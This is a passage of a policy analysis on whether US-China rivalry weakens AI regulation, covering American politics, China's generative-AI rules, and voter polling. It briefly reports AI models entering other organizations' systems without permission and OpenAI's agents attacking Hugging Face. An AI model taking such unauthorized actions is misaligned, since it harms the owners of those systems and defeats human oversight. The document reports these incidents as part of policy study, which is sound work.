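According to Axios, David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. The charge deserves to be taken seriously because Anthropic already admits outside evaluators and limits its own use of new models, so a law requiring both would burden it less than a competitor starting from nothing. Limiting the pace of AI development also tends to keep the leading company ahead. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for slower progress.

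Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September plan, which is some evidence against the accusation because their companies would have less to gain if a speed limit froze the ranking. Legislators could also use a revenue threshold like SB 53's to reduce the advantage for large companies. A rule can protect the public while benefiting the company that proposes it, so the accusation is a better reason to examine the law's details than to have no law.

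Karpf shares Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks competition among a handful of unregulated companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and that the industry should not be trusted to regulate itself. On this view, Amodei's proposals rely too much on the goodwill of companies like his own.

Neither objection depends on China. Sacks had warned Trump in May that a federal review could help China, but his complaint in November was purely domestic. This suggests that he would have opposed the plan even without a foreign competitor, though he may have chosen the argument that best fitted a proposal from a company chief who was himself hawkish on China.

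### Incidents, voters and a new Congress

The incidents that worried Amodei explain the new proposals better than the talks with China do. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post had 172 million views when Mok (2026) described the reaction in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. All this happened before Xi arrived in Washington. Public concern was also high, and an AP-NORC poll in October found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

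On September 29, four days after the summit ended, the White House responded to the incidents with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed by six companies. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated the problem as solved. The signatories accepted that turning their promises into law might eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this. If slightly calmer relations with Beijing made Trump more willing to regulate, the effect was too small to produce any binding duty.

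Congress did not act either, despite the summit, the incidents and the warnings from inside the industry. Three days after the summit, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

The midterm elections changed the prospects for 2027 more than either summit did. Parekh reported that Democrats won both houses, and they will take control in January. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote, so Ted Cruz will lose the chairmanship he used to promote the moratorium on state AI laws. Sanders and Casar will be in the majority, and another measure to override state laws without imposing federal duties will be harder to pass.

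Democratic control of Congress does not guarantee strict AI rules. Zoe Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, both Democrats, opposed SB 1047. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Industry money will also remain in politics. Voters choose a Congress for many reasons, so the election result is weak evidence that they wanted AI legislation.

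### What passage or failure in 2027 would show

The new Congress makes the causal claim harder to test because party control will have changed at the same time as relations with China may be changing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A real easing of AI rivalry would require more than friendly meetings, such as an agreement to inspect each other's safety tests or to relax export controls in return for limits on development. The table lists the main possibilities for a federal law with binding duties on frontier developers.

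| | AI rivalry stays intense | AI rivalry clearly eases |
|---|---|---|
| **The law passes** | Rivalry was not a decisive obstacle. Incidents or the new Congress were enough. | The result fits the causal claim, but the change of Congress could also explain it. |
| **The law fails** | The result fits the causal claim, but also lobbying, a veto for other reasons, or Congress's poor record on technology. | Something other than rivalry was probably blocking the law. |

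If rivalry stays intense, the passage of a strong AI bill in 2027 would be better evidence about whether rivalry is a major obstacle than its failure would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a bill has a 5% chance of becoming law that year if rivalry is a major obstacle and a 20% chance if it is a minor one. Passage would then multiply the odds that rivalry is a minor obstacle by four, while failure would multiply the odds that it is a major one by only about 1.2, because failure was likely in either case.

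Amendments to a bill may be better evidence of why regulation is weak than the final vote. People who fear losing the US lead over China would probably try to remove Amodei's waiting period but could accept audits and incident reports. Companies protecting their profits would probably also oppose penalties, liability and the number of companies covered, as they did with SB 53. If legislators drop only the waiting period, rivalry with China becomes a more plausible cause, although companies also dislike delay.

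The causal claim would gain support if Republicans who had opposed strict rules voted for them after a verifiable agreement with China and cited it as their reason, particularly if donors still wanted them to vote no. It would also gain support if legislators wrote a clause suspending the American rules whenever China abandoned similar ones. If the same Republicans instead changed their votes after another serious AI incident, while Washington was still tightening chip controls, the incident would be the better explanation.

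## China's own AI rules under the same rivalry

If rivalry weakens AI rules in general, it should have weakened them in China too. By most estimates China is behind the United States, so its leaders have at least as much reason as Washington to avoid burdening their developers. Yet Chinese regulators adopted binding rules on generative AI in 2023 and have added to them since, while Congress has passed no comparable law.

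### What the rules require

China regulates AI mainly through measures issued by government agencies. These bind companies, and agencies can write them in months without waiting for the national legislature. The most active agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an internet regulator whose predecessor belonged to the Communist Party's propaganda department.

Since March 2022, companies have had to file with the CAC any recommendation algorithm that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Similar rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023. The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must:

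- file its algorithm and pass a security assessment before launch, if the service could shape opinion or mobilize people
- use lawful training data, and respect intellectual property and personal information
- keep the chatbot's output consistent with "core socialist values"
- stop, delete and report illegal content
- give inspectors access to its training data and algorithms

An accompanying standard requires developers to red-team their models, or deliberately try to make them misbehave. According to *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), it also sets the minimum test data and the level of risk at which a company may release a model. Since September 1, 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, visibly and in the file's metadata.

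On April 10, 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI companions, services that simulate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. The University of Cologne (2026) called the measures the first national rules of their kind and noted that they treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. In July the CAC released a draft law on cyberbullying that covers abuse carried out with AI, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026).

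Rules on catastrophic risk are much less developed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says the 2023 measures laid a foundation for emergency preparedness, and describes a safety framework and emergency guidelines that China updated in September 2025. The framework lists AI agents among the risks to govern, but by October 2026 no agency had issued binding rules for them.

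### The AI law that has not arrived

China still has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work on one (DigiChina's *Forum*, 2023). Observers expected a first draft in late 2024, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*. But in March 2026 the legislature planned only further research on the subject, China Daily reported. Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, described a shift from a standalone law to governing AI through the existing legal system.

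Officials have nevertheless kept promising to speed up AI legislation. In May the State Council said it would accelerate a comprehensive AI law, but it did not include one among the 14 bills it planned to submit that year or in its longer list of bills in preparation, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, repeated the promise in July and on November 3, when one of its officials also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Three days later, legislators ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization and passed a law on Antarctic activities, as People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported, but they did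 not pass an AI law.

Rivalry with the United States could explain the delay, since a comprehensive law might burden companies that are trying to catch up. But legislators elsewhere have also struggled to write a lasting law for a technology that changes every few months, so the delay alone doesn't show which reason mattered.

### The draft and final measures of 2023

The generative AI measures are better evidence because the CAC published a strict draft on April 11, 2023, and the government issued a softer text three months later. The table combines comparisons of the two texts from *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (Sun and Zeng) and *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Angela Huyue Zhang, 2024).

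| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | CAC alone | CAC and six other agencies |
| Uses covered | All, including research | Services offered to the public in mainland China, even from abroad |
| Security assessment before launch | All providers | Only services that could shape opinion or mobilize people |
| Training data | Provider must ensure that it is accurate and objective | Provider must take effective measures to improve it |
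| Accuracy of output | Provider must ensure it | Provider must take measures to improve it |
| Illegal output | Adjust the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop, remove and report it |
| Profiling users from their input | Banned | Ban removed |
| Users who break the rules | Suspend or end their service | A warning or limited functions may be enough |
| Penalty for serious violations | Suspension or termination, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, with no mention of termination or fines |
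| "Core socialist values" | Duty of providers | Duty of providers and users |
| Inspections | Descriptions of data and algorithms | Fewer items, but access to the data and algorithms themselves |

Some of these changes helped companies more than others. The largest fine in the draft was about $14,000, so removing it saved an AI developer almost nothing. The three-month deadline could have forced companies to retrain expensive models repeatedly, and no developer could have kept the promise of accurate output.

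The narrower scope matters most for a race to the frontier. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) points out that the draft would have covered research, while the final rules apply only to services offered to the public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without filing anything under the measures. Abiri does not count the narrower scope as a substantive concession, only the end of blanket licensing and of the clause on truthfulness.

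Enforcement was also mild at first. Eleven companies received approval within about two weeks of the measures taking effect. By January 2024, Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models, and regulators had approved just over 40 of them for public use. Lawyers told Zhang that from late 2023 many companies only had to register their assessment with a local CAC office instead of obtaining a licence. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded*, published in June 2024, still said Chinese AI services needed a government licence, which was probably true under the written rules but less accurate as a description of how they were enforced.

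### Strategic leniency

Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, argues that the measures gave the Chinese public little protection and served mainly to signal to investors, courts and other regulators that the government wanted AI to grow. Outsiders, in Zhang's view, had wrongly thought the measures would hold the industry back. The final text says that the state will take a "tolerant and cautious" approach and encourages cooperation on data, computing power and chips. Zhang calls this approach strategically lenient and thinks it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

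Rivalry is one of several causes in this account. The Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has its own reasons not to hold them back. Zhang writes that American limits on chip exports then further reduced the state's incentive to regulate strictly. If so, an American security control helped weaken the duties of Chinese developers. Zhang also quotes a Chinese legal scholar who wrote that "the failure to develop AI is the biggest threat to our national security". Ted Cruz and Vinod Khosla have made a similar argument about China.

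The final text contains some direct signs of this concern. It encourages "independent innovation" in algorithms, chips and software, nine months after Washington restricted the sale of advanced chips. It also names the country's law on scientific and technological progress as a legal basis, which Duan, Cai and Jin read as a signal in favour of innovation. But China could have encouraged domestic chips without dropping the ban on profiling users.

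Rivalry explains the timing less well. The chip limits were six months old when the CAC published its strict draft, so the rivalry had not made the CAC lenient. Between April and July, Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and other companies commented on the draft, as did research institutes tied to the industry ministry. Six agencies then joined the CAC in issuing the final version, including the planning agency and the ministries of science and industry. Zhang infers that officials who wanted faster development had prevailed over those who wanted tight control. The officials who favored faster development may have been motivated by competition with the United States, growth at home, or both.

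### The economy and the Party's control of information

The government revised the draft while worries about the domestic economy were acute. Consumption and production were falling, and youth unemployment passed 20% in June 2023. Investors were still nervous after a crackdown on large technology companies between 2020 and 2022, which had cut the companies' market value by more than $1 trillion. Restoring confidence would have been a good reason to soften the draft even without a foreign rival.

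The crackdown is evidence against a simple link between rivalry and light rules. In 2017 Beijing announced its plan to lead the world in AI, and a few years later it punished some of the companies best placed to carry it out. Most of the cases concerned consumer platforms, which officials may have considered less strategic than chips or AI, but the government still imposed enormous costs on its own industry despite the rivalry.

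China has also long been lenient towards new industries. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the country's latest Five-Year Plan argues that tolerant regulation was central to the early growth of the Chinese internet, and that the state usually intervenes only once problems become visible and politically important. The 2026 rules on AI companions fit this pattern. They protect users from a commercial product, and the CAC issued them while competition with the United States was fierce.

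The Party's interest in controlling information best explains which rules stayed strict. China had more than 30 sets of rules on online content by the time Zhang wrote. In 2017 it introduced security assessments for online news services, and in 2018 it introduced them for services that could shape opinion. The 2023 measures extended these requirements to a new technology. CEPA's *China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope* describes enforcement as lax unless a company or its product challenges the Party's control.

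In 2023 the Chinese government loosened rules on accuracy, data quality, research and the treatment of users, while keeping its controls on political content and its checks on services that could influence the public. The Trump administration similarly reduced developers' duties and strengthened security controls. Both governments gave up protections for the public more readily than protections for the state. However, the Chinese rules guard against a largely domestic threat and would probably exist even if the United States had no AI industry.

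Content controls are also a poor substitute for safety rules. Zhang notes that the assessments focused on information and that some leading Chinese models had not been rigorously tested for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's test of DeepSeek's R1 on questions about biological weapons supports this.

Rivalry probably contributed to the softer measures, but their timing better fits the economy and the arrival of other agencies. Some officials now treat competition as a reason for more control. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for quickly creating a system to prevent and control AI risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presented the call in the context of AI's growing place in global technological competition.

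### Doubts that China is racing towards general AI

The race argument assumes that China is trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, disputes this. As quoted by Transformer, he calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because believing in it could make it come true.

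In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. Chinese leaders had not made it a national priority, and there was no sign of a crash programme to build it. The government's main aim was to spread AI through the economy and move away from growth based on cheap exports.

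Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reaches a similar view from the planning documents. He told Transformer that the Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals "five years from now", and that the AI+ Initiative, the main national plan for adopting AI, follows that approach. The plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Transformer adds that the government has not tried to concentrate the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would need to do.

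Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, had also raised far less money than OpenAI, about $2 billion in total compared with $13 billion from Microsoft alone. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips, which gives them less reason to commit all their resources to larger models. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks a strategy of adopting AI widely suits China's strengths in industry and data.

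These sources are less independent than they look, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper that Transformer based its article on. But Sheehan and Ng reached their conclusions separately, and anyone can check the AI+ plan itself.

### Evidence of larger ambitions

The strongest evidence against the doubters comes from 2026. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reported that Beijing wants to lead the world in cutting-edge AI, and that Xi Jinping told officials in late January that China was on the cusp of an "epoch-making major technological revolution". The Five-Year Plan released in March says that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

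The planning agency's briefing on July 31 showed how much support the state was prepared to give AI. Its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said that China's computing capacity for AI had reached 2.8 times its level of a year earlier. According to Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, Jiang also cited an estimate of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in computing networks over the plan's five years. That is more than $100 billion a year. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reported that the agency wanted more basic research on training, reasoning efficiency and agents, and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

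Much of this evidence is ambiguous. In the same January speech, Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that mattered because whole economies adopted them, not because one country developed them first. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so the phrase in the Five-Year Plan may be less ambitious than it sounds in English. A computing network can serve hospitals and factories as well as a frontier laboratory, and Jiang warned against a disorderly rush to build such networks.

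On the best reading, China wants to lead in AI and some of its companies want AGI, but the government has not publicly committed to building AGI first. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote before the Five-Year Plan and the July investment figures, so their account probably understates the state's current interest in the frontier. Those figures still do not show that China has a single project to reach it.

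The distinction between the state and its companies matters because a country can overtake a rival without a national plan. The American companies at the frontier did not need one to get there, and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, could in principle take the lead while officials in Beijing focused mostly on factories.

### What this does to the American claim

Many American opponents of regulation warn that a rival without rules will win. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Sheehan are right that Beijing is barely trying to build AGI, the warning is much less urgent, because a short delay to an American model would not let China get there first. Chinese companies could still gain customers during the delay, and China might gain more than the United States from applying AI widely. But those gains belong to the contest for customers that David Sacks describes, in which short delays at the frontier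 matter less.

If China is racing, it is a real rival, but not one "without rules." China assesses influential chatbots before launch, which goes further than SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

The American warning is closer to the truth for work inside the laboratory. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) confirms that the 2023 measures do not apply to internal research and use. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training began, so Bengio and colleagues' claim that Chinese rules were more restrictive holds only for public release. The gap matters more if AI development becomes automated, because that work happens before release. Amodei's proposed waiting period would have no equivalent in Chinese law.

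Zhang's account also partly supports the American warning, since light enforcement can give Chinese companies an advantage regardless of what the rules require. But Zhang was comparing China with a Europe about to enforce its AI Act and a United States with many lawsuits over copyright and privacy. Zhang also warned that leniency could lead to accidents and even disasters, with the government reacting late and at great cost, a risk the United States would also take on if it copied that leniency.

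### The limits of the evidence

All of these judgements are less certain than those about American rules because Chinese decision-making is closed. Newsom published his reasons for vetoing SB 1047, Trump explained himself to reporters, and the Senate recorded every vote on the moratorium. Nobody outside the Chinese government saw the seven agencies negotiate the final measures of 2023. Zhang reconstructs the bargain from differences between the two texts, the agencies' known interests, and interviews with lawyers and legal scholars. This approach is reasonable, but the same differences could have resulted from an order by senior leaders who had the United States in mind.

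The possibility of a secret AGI project also weakens the case that China is not racing, because China could have the same AI+ plan while running one. Such a project would be hard to hide because it would need huge numbers of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, but a small or early effort might escape notice.

Official statements deserve more or less weight depending on their audience. Chinese diplomats gain from telling foreigners that their country wants cooperation and safety, just as American companies gain from telling Congress that China is about to overtake them. Xi's speech in January carries more weight because he was addressing Chinese officials. He told them that AI would bring a revolution and that China must not let it "spiral out of control".

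## Whether the race argument persuades voters

American politicians depend on voters, so rivalry with China could weaken AI rules through public opinion. If most Americans believed that strict rules would let China take the lead in AI, a senator would have an electoral reason to oppose such rules, even if the senator didn't believe the argument. Judging by most surveys, the argument has not persuaded most voters. Americans want their country to lead in AI, but large majorities prefer safety rules to speed when pollsters make them choose.

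### The arms race experiment

The researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported an early test in 2019. They had surveyed 2,000 American adults the year before and told all of them that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others each read one of three short news articles:

- a call for heavy American investment in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official
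- a warning that the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, with a quotation from Elon Musk
- the same warning, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their two answers were almost unrelated.

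Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing support for military investment. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect, but this is weak evidence against the race argument. Even the comparison group had just read about an arms race, so the experiment could not measure the effect of mentioning the rivalry. Its questions were also about military spending, not duties for AI companies, and it took place before ChatGPT existed.

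### Choosing between rules and the lead

The polling firm Change Research asked about the trade-off directly in two polls. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported that majorities in both preferred stricter rules, even if American companies became less competitive (in the first poll) or the United States lost its lead over China (in the second).

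Gallup asked a similar question with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of the NSCAI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reported that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain safety and data-security rules even if that meant slower AI development. Fox News found nearly the same level of support for caution in two polls (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*; Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

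| Poll | Respondents | Cost of rules, or alternative to them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | American companies become less competitive globally | Majority for stricter rules |
| Gallup, 2025 | U.S. adults | Developing AI as quickly as possible, with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% for care, 20% for speed |
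| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | The United States may lose its lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Promoting innovation | 80% for protecting the public, 19% for innovation |

The two Fox polls are a rough check on whether mentioning China changes voters' answers. Only the December question mentioned it, yet about a fifth of voters chose speed or innovation both times. The questions differed in other ways too, but if mentioning China strongly influenced voters, more of them should have chosen speed in December.

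The Change Research polls are more compatible with an effect among Republicans. Swartz reported majority support for stricter rules in each party in 2025. For 2026, when the question named China, the reported result was only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Naming China may have reduced Republican support, but so may a year of President Trump's campaign against state AI laws.

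A serious weakness of forced choices like these is that they leave out how much safety people would get and how much of the lead they would lose. A voter who would accept a two-week delay for testing but not a six-month wait for a licence has no way to say so. The wording can also favour one side. "Careful" sounds better than "rapid" to most people, and Gallup's question about maintaining rules implied that the country already had them.

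### How much American leadership matters to voters

Voters can support rules and still care about the rivalry. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 people and found that in June 2026, 43% of adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. Support for American leadership looked stronger in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), in which 72% of 2,000 respondents rated its importance at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The same share rated their concern about China becoming the leader at 6 or higher.

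Neither survey measured what people would give up for AI leadership. In September 2026, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults how important several goals were. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

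### After hearing both sides

In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults after showing them briefings and arguments that experts on each side had checked (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against testing and auditing AI convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation, but 77% to 84% found the arguments in favour convincing.

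79% of respondents wanted AI systems that make important decisions about people, for example in hiring or healthcare, to pass a government test before anyone could use them. Such a requirement is close to a licence, and Republicans supported it slightly more than Democrats. Support had been 81% in March 2024, so the public had not turned against such rules after the release of DeepSeek's R1 and the administration's Action Plan.

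In questions about a treaty to ban weapons that fire without human control, the argument closest to the race argument was that restraint by the United States and its allies could give their enemies the upper hand. At least 60% of respondents found each argument against the treaty convincing, but 74% still supported the treaty. Many people evidently find such an argument reasonable without accepting its conclusion.

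In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment from December 2025. They showed 14,239 people in seven countries, about 2,000 of them American, pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war, and asked them to choose one from each pair. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either government or companies, and was either national or international. Because these features varied at random, Lundgren and Tallberg could measure how much each one mattered by comparing how often people chose proposals with and without it.

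Putting safety first made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to win than putting innovation first, about four times the effect of either other feature. If the researchers drew each proposal's features independently, half the pairs had the same objective, and a safety proposal would have beaten an innovation proposal about 62% of the time. That is a clear preference, but much weaker than the 80% in the Fox and Gallup polls. The American preference for safety was among the strongest of the seven. But the proposals did not mention falling behind a rival, so the experiment measured how people weigh safety against innovation in general.

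### Evidence that the argument changes minds

The best evidence that voters respond to the race argument comes from America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), a poll run with Newt Gingrich's company Gingrich360. In May 2024 the pollsters asked 2,000 registered voters whether policy should let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or limit its development. They then told respondents that slowing down could make China the world leader, and asked which was the greater risk and whether the Chinese Communist Party would comply with an international agreement, before repeating the first question.

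Support for speed rose from 19% to 33%, while support for limits fell from 66% to 50%. That is a large change after two questions, but there was no comparison group, because every respondent heard the same material. Respondents also heard no counterargument, and hearing a question twice may prompt people to change their answer. Even under conditions that favoured the race argument, America's New Majority Project itself called speed "a minority position".

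Mentioning an enemy can greatly change poll results on other subjects. *Framing the Exit*, an analysis of polls about American military withdrawals, found that support for leaving was about 26 points lower when the question mentioned an enemy victory. Losing a war is more vivid than losing a lead in AI, so the effect on AI rules may be smaller. A good test would tell a random half of the sample about China, then ask everyone about the same specific rule, such as a 30-day review of new models. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI regulation.

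The argument may work best on older people, who also vote more often, though poll figures for subgroups are imprecise. In the New Majority poll, support for limits fell from 73% to 52% among baby boomers and older people, but only from 55% to 53% among Generation Z. Pew Research Center found that 56% of people aged 65 and over considered American leadership highly important, compared with 26% of adults under 30. The oldest voters were more inclined than the youngest to prefer speed in the Fox poll that mentioned China, but more inclined to prefer protecting the public in the one that did not.

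Fear that China will not restrain itself does not always lead to support for light rules. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups to find effective messages about AI risk. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, but most of these men wanted a binding international agreement. They may not expect China to keep one, since 74% of voters in the New Majority poll did not trust the Communist Party to comply.

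### Sponsors and weakly held opinions

Organizations with a stake in the answer paid for several of these polls. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, about three-quarters of voters in both parties preferred a careful approach over a race, TIME reported in 2024. A March 2026 poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers, found that AI guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). Sponsors can choose favourable wording and decide which results to publish. But Fox News, Gallup and a project linked to Gingrich also found more support for limits than for speed, so sponsorship cannot explain the overall pattern.

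Many people have not thought much about the AI race. Pew Research Center found that 36% of adults thought China was ahead in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and 33% were unsure. Most estimates put the United States ahead. People who think China already leads see no American lead to protect, though they may still want the United States to catch up.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed voters a statement by David Sacks, without naming him, about helping American companies "win" by removing red tape. 35% agreed, 21% disagreed and 44% did neither, which suggests that the argument has limited opposition as well as limited support. Toscano and Stone work with the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal preemption of state AI laws.

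Opinions this weakly held can also shift towards regulation. Most people in the Engagious groups had not heard that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Warnings from AI executives had not convinced the conservatives that AI could be catastrophic, but a description of the attack made the danger seem much more plausible.

### Why officials and lobbyists matter more

If politicians were following voters, they would probably favour more rules. Trump has opposed slowing AI development because China might benefit, but 67% of adults disapprove of how he handles AI (Ortutay and Sanders). Even among Republicans, 54% think AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Earlier decisions did not follow voters either. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 although Californians supported it, and Trump stopped the order on testing frontier models after a call from Sacks.

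The race argument is common among the people who make and influence AI regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, identified "AI nationalism" running through them, the belief that American AI companies were doing necessary work that promoted the country's values and interests. One witness, Rijul Gupta of the company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's regulations. Rivalry with China can therefore be used to argue against rules whether China is thought to have too few or too many.

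Officials who accept the rivalry do not all vote the same way. At a 2025 hearing, Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and Abiri quotes Senator Maria Cantwell as also wanting to "win against China" there. Weeks later, she helped defeat Cruz's moratorium on state AI laws. Lobbyists and donors may explain more of this difference than fear of China does.

Because voters don't rank AI high among their concerns, a politician who ignores majority opinion on it loses few votes and may gain donations, which helps lobbyists. In a close election, advertisements that call a politician soft on China need to persuade only a few people, so the race argument could matter even though most voters reject it.

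Voters can also punish politicians for supporting weak rules. Toscano and Stone described a candidate to each respondent, choosing the candidate's party and position on AI at random, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to support the candidate. In the states where Trump had done best, Republican candidates who favoured preemption lost support among voters of both parties. The actual penalty is probably smaller, because real elections involve many other issues and people are poor judges of what would change their vote. But a Republican senator from Tennessee or Louisiana also has to think about primary elections, where a small number of committed voters can decide the result.

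Neither party has a secure advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% thought neither party would do a good job. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll the same month. Either party could therefore gain by taking up the issue, most easily on jobs, data centres and children's safety, where AI affects people directly. Few voters would notice if Congress dropped a waiting period for models used inside a laboratory, so lobbyists can more easily weaken that kind of rule.

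## How scenario builders can represent rivalry and domestic rules

Scenario builders write several contrasting stories about the future so that a government, company or charity can test its plans against each. A scenario builder who covers both rivalry with China and American AI rules has to decide from incomplete evidence how the two are linked. That decision affects which futures readers see and what they conclude about the value of better relations with China.

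### Axes and the independence rule

*The Futures Toolkit*, a manual from the British Government Office for Science, describes the usual way to build scenarios. A group lists the forces changing its field and charts each by importance and uncertainty. Those that are both very important and very uncertain are candidates for scenario axes. The group then crosses two axes to make a grid and writes a story for each of the four corners. In a project on reaching net zero emissions, one axis was social cohesion and trust in institutions, and the other was growth and technological progress, each running from low to high.

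The toolkit tells builders to choose independent axes so that the stories contrast. The United Nations Development Programme's guide *Creative approach 2x2 scenarios* says the two forces should not "overlap in scope or effects". If, for example, rivalry and weak rules always occurred together, two of the grid's four corners would describe impossible worlds.

Scenario builders can use rivalry and domestic rules as the two axes of a grid because every combination is plausible enough to merit a scenario. The axes don't have to be statistically independent, and hardly any two important uncertainties about AI are. China adopted binding rules for chatbots in the middle of the rivalry, so fierce competition can coexist with strict rules. Congress failed to regulate social media for reasons that had little to do with China, so rules can also be weak without rivalry.

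The right axes also depend on who will use the scenarios. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed scenario methods for AI, points out that one actor may be able to change something that another must take as given. An American senator can vote on AI rules, so the senator should treat them as options to test against different futures. A British official can't vote on American rules and should treat them as an uncertainty, like the rivalry.

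### Four ways to draw the link

| Structure | What the builder assumes | What it hides | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged axis | Fierce rivalry and weak rules always come together | Fierce rivalry with strict rules, and calm relations with weak ones | Another uncertainty matters more to the user |
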